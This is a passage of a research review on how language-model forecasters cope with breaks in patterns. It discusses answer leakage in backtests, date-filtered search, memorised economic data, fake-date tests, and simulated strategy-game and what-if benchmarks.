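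News made little difference on average in this study. Across the four models and six categories, average accuracy was 63.7% without news and 62.2% with it. With news, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% in finance and from 52% to 59% in sports, but fell from 63% to 49% in entertainment and from 68% to 58% in technology. These changes are uncertain because each category had only 25 questions. The study's Brier scores also look unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitics questions correctly but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have exceeded (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 0.34.

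The models in FABench probably gained more because they could choose their own searches and read whole pages. Karkar and Chopra searched once per question, using the question's text. Their results are therefore better evidence about the risks of pasting snippets into a prompt than about how a current agent uses news.

In the Gaganyaan and tariff cases, the models predicted a change that didn't happen, whereas critics mainly say language models predict too little change.

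### Revising forecasts as news arrives

News about a break often arrives in pieces, so a forecaster has to keep revising. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time. An agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister, and about 7.1 million older articles. Each simulated day, the agent receives new articles and the answers to any questions that have resolved, then decides which forecasts to revise.

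The questions have no answer options. The agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. Goel and colleagues score the forecast as

1 − Σ (p − y)²

where y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and the sum includes the correct answer even if the agent didn't name it. A fully confident correct answer scores 1, making no forecast scores 0, and a fully confident wrong answer scores −1.

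Goel and colleagues made the questions hard by removing those that models could confidently answer from searches limited to June 2025. This selection partly explains the low accuracy, and it makes new information matter more than it would on a typical benchmark. The best agent, which used GPT 5.5, had the following results.

| What GPT 5.5 had to work with | Accuracy of its most likely answer |
|---|---|
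| No new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| New articles each day, while it revised its own forecasts | 24.8% |
| All articles up to the day before resolution, with each question asked afresh | 31.2% |

Daily news raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points when the agent revised its earlier forecasts. Asking the same model for a new forecast raised accuracy by another 6.4 points, although the revising agent could have read the same articles by then. The revising agent therefore missed almost half of the improvement that current news made possible. Neither old training data nor unpublished facts can explain this loss, because the model and the available articles were the same.

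The problem may come from divided attention rather than poor weighing of evidence. In the fresh test, the agent could concentrate on one question, but in the simulation it had to handle hundreds, so it may have failed to revisit a question or search for the right article. The quality of the search matters. When Goel and colleagues replaced the agent's own research with a single search for the question's title, accuracy fell by about half.

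Goel and colleagues also tested more directly whether agents stick to old forecasts, by starting every agent with the poor initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest model. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on these by similar amounts, but every agent finished below zero and would have done better by withdrawing all its forecasts. The three had finished above zero when they used the same tools but started with their own forecasts. The agents also saw their negative scores as questions resolved, so they had reason to distrust the inherited forecasts.

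This is stronger evidence of anchoring than the GPT 5.5 comparison, since only the starting forecasts differed. But the agents may not have reconsidered every forecast, so it doesn't show that they read the news and underweighted it. Either way, someone who relies on such an agent during a crisis may be left with an early forecast based on the old pattern after the news has changed. Asking a new agent that can't see the old forecast is a simple precaution.

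Removing all memory would be a mistake, however. Goel and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated their own earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident, but all three models they tested without memory did worse. When a search returned weak or old evidence, notes helped an agent keep a reasonable forecast instead of switching to a plausible but unsupported one.

Agents can also revise well when the evidence builds up clearly. On the Nepal question, GPT 5.5's probabilities tracked Polymarket's with a short delay. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to their archive, which lacks social-media posts.

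### Telling a model that a change is coming

A forecaster may also detect a break from the data alone. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied this ability in transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 examples. Each sequence began with one linear rule linking inputs to outputs, then switched to a different rule at some point between the 10th and 20th example.

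A forecaster who doesn't know when the break happens can do no better, on average, than to weigh every possible date:

forecast = Σ wₖ mₖ

Here mₖ is the best prediction if the break came after example k, and wₖ is the probability of that date given the data so far. If all dates were equally likely beforehand, and the data are nine times as probable with a break after example 12 as with a break after example 15, the earlier date gets nine times the weight. As new examples arrive, the weight moves towards the true date and the old data lose their influence.

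Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this calculation, and their trained models came close to it. In their test, the rule changed after example 12. Models that weren't given the date of the change made errors almost ten times the usual size on the next example and needed several more examples to recover. A model given the date in advance avoided the large error, even though it had no information yet about the new rule. It was also more accurate before then because its predictions didn't have to allow for a possible change.

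The models without the date performed about as well as possible, so their large error just after the break doesn't indicate a defect. The experiment doesn't show that language models do equally well, because every sequence in the small models' training contained exactly one break, and language models don't get such training from internet text.

Dudley and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a transformer that other researchers had trained to make predictions from tables of numbers, on real data. They used infectious-disease records from Thailand between 1980 and 2021, around known policy changes. They always told the model whether cases were likely to go up or down, and in some versions of the test they also told it how far away in time the policy change was. Adding the timing reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. These forecasts covered the next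 three time steps, so they extended past the change. The advantage shrank afterwards, because the new data already showed what had happened. Adding the dates of Federal Reserve announcements also reduced errors in next-day forecasts of a US interest rate and the S&P 500.

*Your AI Forecaster Is Flying Blind*, a newsletter article (LLMQuant, 2026), presents the 25% improvement as the benefit of telling a model that "something is about to change". That is too general, because the figure applies only to forecasts made just before the change, and TabPFN was also given the likely direction. A vague warning may help much less. In Merrill and colleagues' tests of language models, it usually helped less than naming the subject did. TabPFN also received the timing as a number in a table, so its improvement doesn't show how a language model would use the same date in a news article.

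## Live questions and backtests: testing on real breaks without revealing the answer

Live questions are the most trustworthy test of a forecaster because their answers don't exist yet, so they can't be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. But researchers can't choose when a pattern will break. If a serious crisis occurs in a field once every ten years on average, a six-month test has only about a 5% chance of including one.

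History contains plenty of breaks, and a backtest gives results at once, but language models were trained on text about those breaks. This leakage makes any forecaster look too good, and in a test of non-routine conditions it can also hide the weakness being tested for. Suppose a model with no memory of the events would always give a 90% chance that the pattern continues. If it partly remembers that the pattern broke, its forecast might fall to 45%, and it would wrongly appear able to anticipate breaks.

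| | Brier score without memory | Brier score with half a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern continues | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Pattern breaks | 0.81 | 0.2025 |

Memory hardly changes the routine score, which was already close to zero, but it removes three quarters of the error after a break. The difference between the rows shrinks from 0.80 to 0.20, although the model's judgment hasn't improved.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

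The answer can leak most directly through the training data. Testers usually try to prevent this by choosing events after the model's stated cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about later events. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

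Later events can also shape search results. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after COVID-19 appeared. Every page may be old and accurate, but the search engine ranks them using what people have cared about since, so a filter that checks pages one by one can't remove this hint.

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have reached that age, so a model that can identify the test as a backtest run in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. One dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only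 if war had broken out.

Questions written from news reports have a similar problem. One question in Daily Oracle, the news-based benchmark described earlier, is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on one block of Omira Street in Detroit. Nobody would ask that without knowing the answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on Daily Oracle's four-option questions, without giving it any articles. Its accuracy reached up to 80%, compared with 25% for guessing, apparently because it learned how the questions were written.

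News also covers change more often than stability, so a test built from news articles will overstate the skill of a forecaster who expects change, and may miss level persistence. Such a test can also omit breaks. If a company closes early in the year, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a program that turns articles into questions is unlikely to produce one about the company's autumn revenue. The correct answer would be zero, and a forecast extrapolated from past revenue would be badly wrong.

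Correlated outcomes can make a lucky forecaster look skilled. Many questions asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025 depended on the presidential election. A model that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do very well on all of them if that candidate won, while a calibrated model that allowed for both results would look mediocre either way. Hundreds of questions about spring 2020 likewise depend largely on one pandemic. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

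### Why date filters don't keep later pages out

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-limited searches reveal the answer. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting the search to pages from before the question opened. A language model then checked each page for later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions when they searched with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

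One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text was unchanged, but the page linked to a report of a launch in December 2023. For a question about war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the search found a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war, which suggested that the answer was no.

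El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave away the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks. The average gap across all questions would be smaller, because they chose these 93 for their leaks. About 46% of pages contained later information when the date limit was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

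For 60 questions, *ForecastGym* (2026) compares forecasts based on search results saved while the questions were open with forecasts based on date-filtered searches run after they had settled. This comparison doesn't rely on a model to sort the pages. Forecasts from the saved results had a Brier score of 0.224. The later searches gave scores of 0.137 with the search service Tavily, 0.080 with Exa and 0.194 with Serper, though the Serper score was not significantly better than the score from the saved results.

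Some researchers add a language model that reads each page and removes leaks. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* that checking dates alone misses some leaks. For example, Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for a stock has an old address and an old date in the search index, but its table extends to the present. When the paper's filter blocked such leaks on 61 questions, the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale.

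However, their filter is given the correct answer and removes any page that strongly implies it. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove old articles that only hint at the outcome. In a test of breaks, those articles may be the warnings that a good forecaster would have noticed, so removing them could make a model seem unable to detect a change. The page reviewer in FABench avoids this problem because it isn't given the answer.

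### What models remember about the economy

Economic history is an obvious source of breaks, but models remember some of it in great detail. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past American statistics without a search tool. For the 2010s, the model's typical error (root mean square) was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, so a backtest on either series could easily measure memory instead of forecasting skill. Its memory of quarterly economic growth was much worse, with a typical error of 1.07 points.

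Statisticians revise growth figures after first publishing them, and the model mixed the versions up. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first published figures, a mixture of about two thirds first estimate and one third revised figure best matched its answers. A model asked to forecast from a past date may therefore start with corrections that nobody had at the time. Databases can cause the same error. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a backtest using those databases would give the forecaster an early sign of trouble that investors didn't have.

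The model also made mistakes about which data had been published by a given day. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it which month's figures were the latest available for each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series named a month whose figures had not yet been published. The opposite error, naming an older month when newer figures were available, was more common. A prompt designed to reduce this second error made the model name unpublished inflation figures more often.

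Crane and colleagues also told the model to forecast the next quarter using only information available at the time. Its forecasts were only modestly less accurate than when it could use everything it knew, and about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. This result is suspicious but doesn't prove leakage, since the model could be good at forecasting.

They therefore tested whether later data influenced the model's estimates of past growth. They measured how far each quarter's growth differed from professional forecasts, then checked whether this surprise was related to the model's estimate for the previous quarter. If the model ignored later data, as instructed, there should be no relation. They found one both before and after 1990, excluding 2020, but only after adjusting for actual growth and the professional forecasts. They call the evidence preliminary, but if it is right,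 the model's estimate for the quarter just before a downturn is already partly influenced by the downturn.

### Telling a model to forget

A simple remedy would be to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 when forecasting 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models should also do about equally well on both if the instruction worked.

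The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. The remaining 52% is a share of the original gap, not a 52% difference in the Brier score. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the remaining gap, with averages between 0.064 and 0.097 when comparing types of model but about 0.13 when comparing models with people.

A comparison of two models gives clearer evidence that memory is responsible. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so greater skill is unlikely to explain its lead on the earlier ones.

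The remaining gap was 0.111 for geopolitics and 0.010 for business. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder for models to suppress. They didn't measure coverage directly, but if they are right, a financial crash or pandemic that people have written about for years is among the worst choices for a backtest.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can apparently use what it remembers without mentioning it. In the reasoning models, 98.8% of the written explanations didn't mention forbidden knowledge, a slightly higher share than in the other models. Yet with a simple prompt and the cutoff instruction, the reasoning models had the larger gap, at 0.086 compared with 0.064.

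### The same figures under another date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) offer a way to detect this kind of memory. They gave models the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the true date and the other gave it as February 2030. Both versions instructed the model to use no knowledge from the three years before the true date or from any time after it, apart from the figures in the prompt. A model that follows this instruction should give the same range of forecasts in both versions.

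They collected 100 forecasts for each version and compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of forecasts at or below x in each set. If 70% of the forecasts with the true date are at or below 1%, but only 20% of those with the fake date are, D is at least 0.5. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large.

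The test covered 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed it for all three quantities, even after a correction for the 80 comparisons (p at most 0.008). The differences were especially noticeable around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When given the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. When the date was changed to 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. In a normal backtest, the models would appear to have predicted the recession from the figures, when much of that prediction depended on the date.

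This doesn't prove that the models used knowledge from after November 2008. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read, Kimi-K2 often mentioned financial stress and interest-rate cuts from before the forecast date. The prompt had forbidden this knowledge, but a forecaster in 2008 would have had it. Direct references to later events were rare, though the models may have used them without saying so. The test can also fail because a model reacts to the date itself. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. Comparing the same months removed some of that effect, but a large difference remained.

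The test is therefore more useful for detecting an untrustworthy backtest than for fixing one. Eliseev and Seleznev suggest that if a model passed, researchers might use its fake-date forecasts to measure its accuracy on historical data. They couldn't try this because no model has passed, and they warn that a model might recognise a historical episode from the figures alone. They think the correct method is to test a model only on periods after its release, but say those periods provide too little economic data for confident conclusions.

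### Questions after the cutoff, with documents saved in time

Testing only on recent events also limits which breaks a test can include. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between a model's stated cutoff and the first question, or starting from the model's release date. FABench leaves no such margin for Claude Opus 5.5, whose stated cutoff is the month before the questions start. The period available for testing is getting shorter as developers train on more recent text. A comparison of several models must also use questions from after the latest of their cutoffs, which leaves mostly questions with near deadlines.

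Saving documents while questions are still open makes better use of this short period. Liptay and colleagues did this for BTF-2, the question set that included the EU sanctions. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. The team stored about 10,100 web pages for each question, and agents can search and read only those pages. The agents can't see later edits, and researchers can run the same test many times.

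Running an agent several times on the same question helps to separate an unlucky search from a persistent error. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of these outcomes may have been unlikely, so the team also built a stronger forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.119 compared with the agent's 0.130. If the stronger forecaster did much better on a question, the agent's failure was less likely to be bad luck.

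Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the agent's forecasts, chosen because they had the worst scores or did worst relative to the stronger system. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24. One recurring error was to extrapolate a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted the process behind it, which is the weakness critics describe. Liptay and colleagues don't say how many of the 24 forecasts contained this error.

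Agents searching stored pages can find only what the researchers saved. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the search tool also orders those pages by today's Google rankings, so later events can still influence what an agent reads first. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead takes articles from a dated news collection with fixed monthly snapshots. Researchers can search these snapshots with their own tools, but they contain only news.

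Saved pages also don't help with newer models, which may have learned the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026, after the BTF-2 questions had resolved, and its forecasts seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. FutureSearch has since released BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2, and evaluated agents on it between June and August 2026. BTF-3 adds several hundred numeric questions, which can be used to measure how far a forecast overshoots. FutureSearch counts 2,386 questions, while Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page lists 1,907. Each edition covers only the breaks that occurred while its questions were open.

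### Models trained on older text, and disguised data

Famous crises could be used in backtests if the models had never read about them. A model trained only on text from before 2008, for example, could not remember how the financial crisis ended. Crane and colleagues mention two projects, by Suproteem Sarkar and by Songrun He and co-workers, that trained series of models on text up to known dates. Such training is expensive, and in January 2026 Eliseev and Seleznev knew only of date-limited models several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. The difference in size is a serious limitation because Merrill and colleagues found that errors after rapid growth increase with capability, so a small model's success on 2008 would be little evidence of how a much larger one would perform. The training text would also need reliable dates, since pages updated after the cutoff could include later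 events.

Disguising the data is cheaper and works with any model. Some economists have removed company names from news headlines or business accounts before asking for a forecast, as Merrill and colleagues did with the labels on their historical series. But a disguise also hides information that a forecaster should use. Naming the type of series but not the place or date, as they did in their second measles experiment, restores some of that information while giving the model less help in recalling the outcome than full labels would.

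Researchers can also look for breaks that few people wrote about. The small gap that Li and colleagues found for business questions suggests that models retain less information about such events, or at least suppress it more easily. In this respect, the pause in the EU's sanctions amendments is a better test case than the 2008 crash. But obscure events leave fewer warnings for a forecaster to find. Researchers also still have to choose cases without looking at the outcome, or a forecaster who always predicts change will get the best score.

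## Simulated worlds and imposed changes as tests

Nobody has written about how a newly simulated world turns out, so a language model can't have memorized the outcome. Researchers can start a game or a simulated epidemic, stop it partway, collect forecasts and then let it continue. If they need more crises, they can run more simulations. They can also go back to the same starting point, change one thing and run the simulation again, which real history doesn't allow. But a simulation is much simpler than the real world, so forecasting results may not carry over.

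### A strategy game stopped at turn 60

ForecastBench-Sim, the source of the game results described earlier, uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Lee and colleagues let computer players run each game and save it at turn 60. A program turns the saved position into a report of about 300 lines, with six maps. The report covers each civilization's government, treasury, cities and technologies, with their history at five-turn intervals and a log of events. Forecasters see only this report and can't search the web, so differences in retrieval don't affect the results.

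In one game, the largest civilization, the Komi, had 19 cities and 261 gold at turn 60. At its most recent rate of 41 gold every five turns, its treasury would reach about 2,000 by turn 270. At its average percentage growth rate since turn 1, it would reach about 85,000. Another civilization, the Swiss, had no cities or territory, yet its treasury had risen at every reading since turn 25 and stood at 455 gold. A forecaster has to judge how long the Swiss treasury can keep growing.

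The questions are about seven later turns, from turn 90 to turn 270 in steps of 30. One question is how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240, and a matching yes-or-no question is whether they will have more than 25. The program continues the game without showing it to the forecaster, so it can score every answer at once. Lee and colleagues divide the CRPS by fixed ranges, such as 40 cities and 2,000 gold.

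A model could also forecast badly because it misread the report. The benchmark checks for this with questions about turn 60 itself, whose answers are in the report. The nine models that Lee and colleagues selected for detailed comparison had Brier scores below 0.032 on these questions, and four of them made almost no errors on the numeric ones. These checks show that the models can find the figures, but not whether they understand what the figures imply, since the agent that misjudged the EU sanctions also had its facts right.

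### Errors at longer horizons

The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numeric ones from 11 games. The nine selected models had these average scores, where lower is better:

| Score | 30 turns ahead | 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.264 |
| CRPS as a share of the fixed range | 0.134 | 0.639 |

The CRPS rose 4.8-fold. The Brier score rose much less and was worst, at 0.287, for forecasts 150 turns ahead. Much of this increase may be because distant turns are harder to forecast.

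A simulation makes it possible to separate that difficulty from the forecaster's own error. Lee and colleagues propose running the game many times from the same position with different random numbers, then scoring a forecast against how often the event happened. Suppose an event has a true probability q and happens in a share f of N runs. The expected squared difference between a forecast p and that share is

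E[(p − f)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N

With one run, this is the ordinary Brier score. As N grows, the part that comes from the event's uncertainty shrinks, while the forecaster's error remains. In the earlier example of a 95% forecast for an event with a true probability of 60%, 100 runs would reduce the expected score from 0.3625 to about 0.125, almost all of which is the forecaster's error. Historical tests can't do this because each event happened only once.

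The existing scores suggest that some of the error comes from the models. The uncertainty term q(1 − q) can't exceed 0.25, so an average Brier score above 0.25 must include forecasting errors, unless the 11 games had unusual outcomes.

### What an event indicates and what it causes

Many breaks in a pattern follow a decision, such as a lockdown or a currency reform. Forecasting what comes next requires knowing what the decision causes, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. In Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten, American voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president. A bad economy after a Democratic victory would then not be evidence that the victory caused it.

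The same problem arises in the game. Suppose half of all civilizations are strong and half are weak, and strong ones are four times as likely to become republics. Among republics, strong civilizations have a 70% chance of growing and weak ones 30%. Four out of five republics are therefore strong, so a civilization that became a republic on its own has a 62% chance of growing. If researchers turn a randomly chosen civilization into a republic, the chance is 50%, because strong and weak civilizations are equally likely to be chosen.

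Statisticians write do(X) for a change that someone imposes. If s stands for a civilization's strength, the two forecasts are

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, s) · P(s | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, s) · P(s)

In the first formula, the event X changes the forecaster's estimate of how strong the civilization is. In the second, it doesn't.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a machine could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones by adding other circumstances as variables. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for a machine. The method works only if the variables include everything that influences both the change and the outcome. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. Some commercial tools already distinguish conditional from causal forecasts.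 FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to one function for asking what follows if the world turns out a certain way, and to another for choices they control, such as how much to fund a project.

Language models have had trouble even with ordinary conditional questions. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. He gives no figures. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they expected results from a new benchmark within a few months, but the institute doesn't appear to have published any yet.

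### Two imposed changes and a placebo

To test imposed changes, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, altered the copy and let it continue. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without information about the change and one with it. The researchers compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game.

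All nine selected models did better when given information about the change. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. This is consistent with the institute's earlier finding, because information about a change can improve a model's forecasts and still leave them worse than its forecasts on ordinary questions. Parts of the gold test may be easy, since a model could improve a treasury forecast just by adding 500 to it.

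Lee and colleagues used a placebo, a condition that changed nothing, to check whether the improvement came from the wording of the question rather than the change itself. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine models. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with the placebo and 0.360 with the real change of government. They conclude that the model responded to the content of the condition and not just to its wording.

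However, the paper doesn't specify whether the 0.360 refers to outcomes in the original game or the altered one. If it refers to the original game, a worse score is expected, because the model was forecasting the altered one. To raise the score that much on identical outcomes, the model's forecasts would have had to move by at least 19 percentage points (root mean square). That would be a strong response, but it wouldn't show that the forecasts moved in the right direction.

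If the 0.360 refers to the altered game, the model did worse than it would have by answering 50% every time. The paper's appendix describes the result as a sharp worsening, which would fit either case. If the 0.169 came from the original game and the 0.360 from the altered one, part of the rise could come from the outcomes themselves.

Scoring both forecasts in both games would remove the ambiguity:

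| Forecast | Score in the original game | Score in the altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Made without knowing of the change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after a change the model didn't know about |
| Made knowing of the change | Should be worse if the change matters | Should be better than the score above it |

Even a complete version of this test would measure only how well a model works out the consequences of a change after being told that the change has happened. In many non-routine conditions, the hard part is predicting the change itself.

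### Changes larger than any in the history

A model may correctly forecast the effect of a change that resembles past ones but fail on a larger one. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WhatIf-Bench* with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They took 100 realistic time series, such as the processor load of a computer in a data centre, and added effects of known size from inputs that an operator could change.

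Each task shows a history in which one to five inputs changed for a while and the series responded. The model also receives the future values of the inputs and must forecast the response. The future change repeats one from the history in "replay" tasks, while in "novel" tasks the inputs go beyond any values seen before. The skill score is the percentage by which the model's error is lower than the error from repeating the last value.

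| Forecaster | Skill on replay tasks | Skill on novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| XGBoost, a standard statistical method | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the remaining error rose from about 15% of the simple forecast's error to about 50%. The model had the timing and size of the change in advance, so that information isn't enough when a change goes beyond past experience. The statistical methods lost even more accuracy, although Ashok and colleagues used them in their simplest form. These results don't support Denev's claim that models with few parameters adapt better.

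Some of the loss is unavoidable. An input's effect may level off at high values, and a forecaster can't learn this from a history without high values. If five inputs always changed together and the history contains only one or two such changes, no forecaster can tell which input had which effect. Claude's skill on novel tasks was 75% with one input and 19% with five, while the number of inputs made little difference on replay tasks. When the history contained more changes, Claude's skill on novel tasks rose from 24% to 58%. Lack of evidence therefore explains part of the loss, but 58% is far below Claude's skill on replay tasks.

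The rule that links inputs to outcomes never changes in these tasks, so they test how well a model can apply a rule outside the range where it learned it, not how well it handles regime change. They also can't show whether models set the p90 too high, because Ashok and colleagues asked the language models only for a median. Requests for many quantiles led to formatting errors.

### Too many outcomes below p10, but a capability effect at p90

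Two earlier results from the strategy game seem to conflict. At the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' p10, which suggests that the forecasts fail mainly at the lower end. But more capable models lost accuracy mainly at p90, the upper end.

Both can be true, because the p10 result describes models in general and the p90 result describes differences between them. Suppose a treasury has an even chance of ending at 100 gold or at 1,000. Two models set the same p10 but different p90s:

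| | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| p10 | 300 | 300 |
| Outcomes below p10 | 50% | 50% |
| Average pinball loss at p10 | 125 | 125 |
| p90 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Outcomes below p90 | 50% | 100% |
| Average pinball loss at p90 | 85 | 245 |

Both models badly underestimate the chance of a collapse. A p10 of 100 would have reduced the loss at that quantile from 125 to 45. Both make the same mistake, so it doesn't explain why one scores worse than the other. The whole difference comes from p90, where the more capable model's forecast covers more of the outcomes but incurs a large loss because it is far too high.

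The game data fit this pattern. Merrill and colleagues found that the share of outcomes below p90 rose with capability, while the share below p10 did not. For the four quantities that often decline, an average of 44% of outcomes fell below the median forecast and 61% fell below p90. Only 17% therefore fell between the two, instead of the expected 40%, so the typical model's range was also too narrow on the upper side.

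The two errors need different remedies. A developer who only lowered the p90 of the more capable models might make them perform as well as the weaker ones, but all the models would still assign too little probability to a collapse. A test should therefore report how often outcomes fall below each forecast quantile as well as how the models rank.

### Whether results from a game apply to real forecasts

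The breaks in the game may be routine to someone who knows it. Large falls in the treasury happen in about nine cases out of ten, so a person who had watched a few games to the end would expect one. The models saw only one game, up to turn 60, so their errors may come from lacking a base rate for collapses rather than from misjudging a broken pattern. Researchers could test this by giving the models the full histories of several finished games and checking whether they then allow for a collapse. Ashok and colleagues found that forecasts improved with more past changes, which suggests that these histories might help.

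The game also leaves out much of what makes real breaks hard to forecast. Its rules are fixed, and its computer players follow a program. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in such a world may not transfer to one where opponents adapt. The Lucas critique concerns people who change their behaviour because they expect a new policy. The game's players have no such expectations, so it doesn't test that critique. It also doesn't test the argument that human decisions make geopolitics unpredictable for machines.

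It is also unclear whether anyone could do much better. The ten people in the human pilot were members of the general public with no special knowledge of the game, and their average error was 0.171 of the fixed range. Combining their answers reduced the error to 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly. Experienced players might do much better. The answer format also protected the participants from extreme errors, because they divided their probability among five preset ranges, while the models could name any number.

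Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that the benchmark measures a general skill. Across 30 models, accuracy on its yes-or-no questions correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions, though with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation was strongest, at 0.63, for forecasts 30 turns ahead, where the recent past is the best guide. It fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210 turns.

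Capable models tend to do well on any test, so scores on the two benchmarks would correlate even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. General capability has a correlation of 0.48 with yes-or-no scores on ForecastBench-Sim and 0.68 with those on ForecastBench. Controlling for general capability reduces the correlation between the benchmarks from 0.43 to roughly 0.16, although the three correlations used to calculate this come from slightly different sets of models. The comparison covers only yes-or-no questions, so it provides no evidence on whether the large numeric errors carry over to real forecasts.

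Differences in scores between kinds of question may transfer from a game to real events better than the scores themselves. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that real events are harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the extra difficulty of conditional or causal questions may be the same in both. Testing this in the game would require asking ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same games. Lee and colleagues have not yet released questions about events that occur naturally during a game, which would require many more than 11 games.

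## How to measure the loss of accuracy: question groups, scores and sample size

A test of the suspected weakness needs a group of routine questions, a group of non-routine ones, and a reference forecaster who answers both. If the language model's accuracy falls more than the reference forecaster's on the non-routine questions, added difficulty alone can't explain the model's loss. The same design works for live questions, simulations, and backtests without leakage.

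### Labelling questions before the outcome is known

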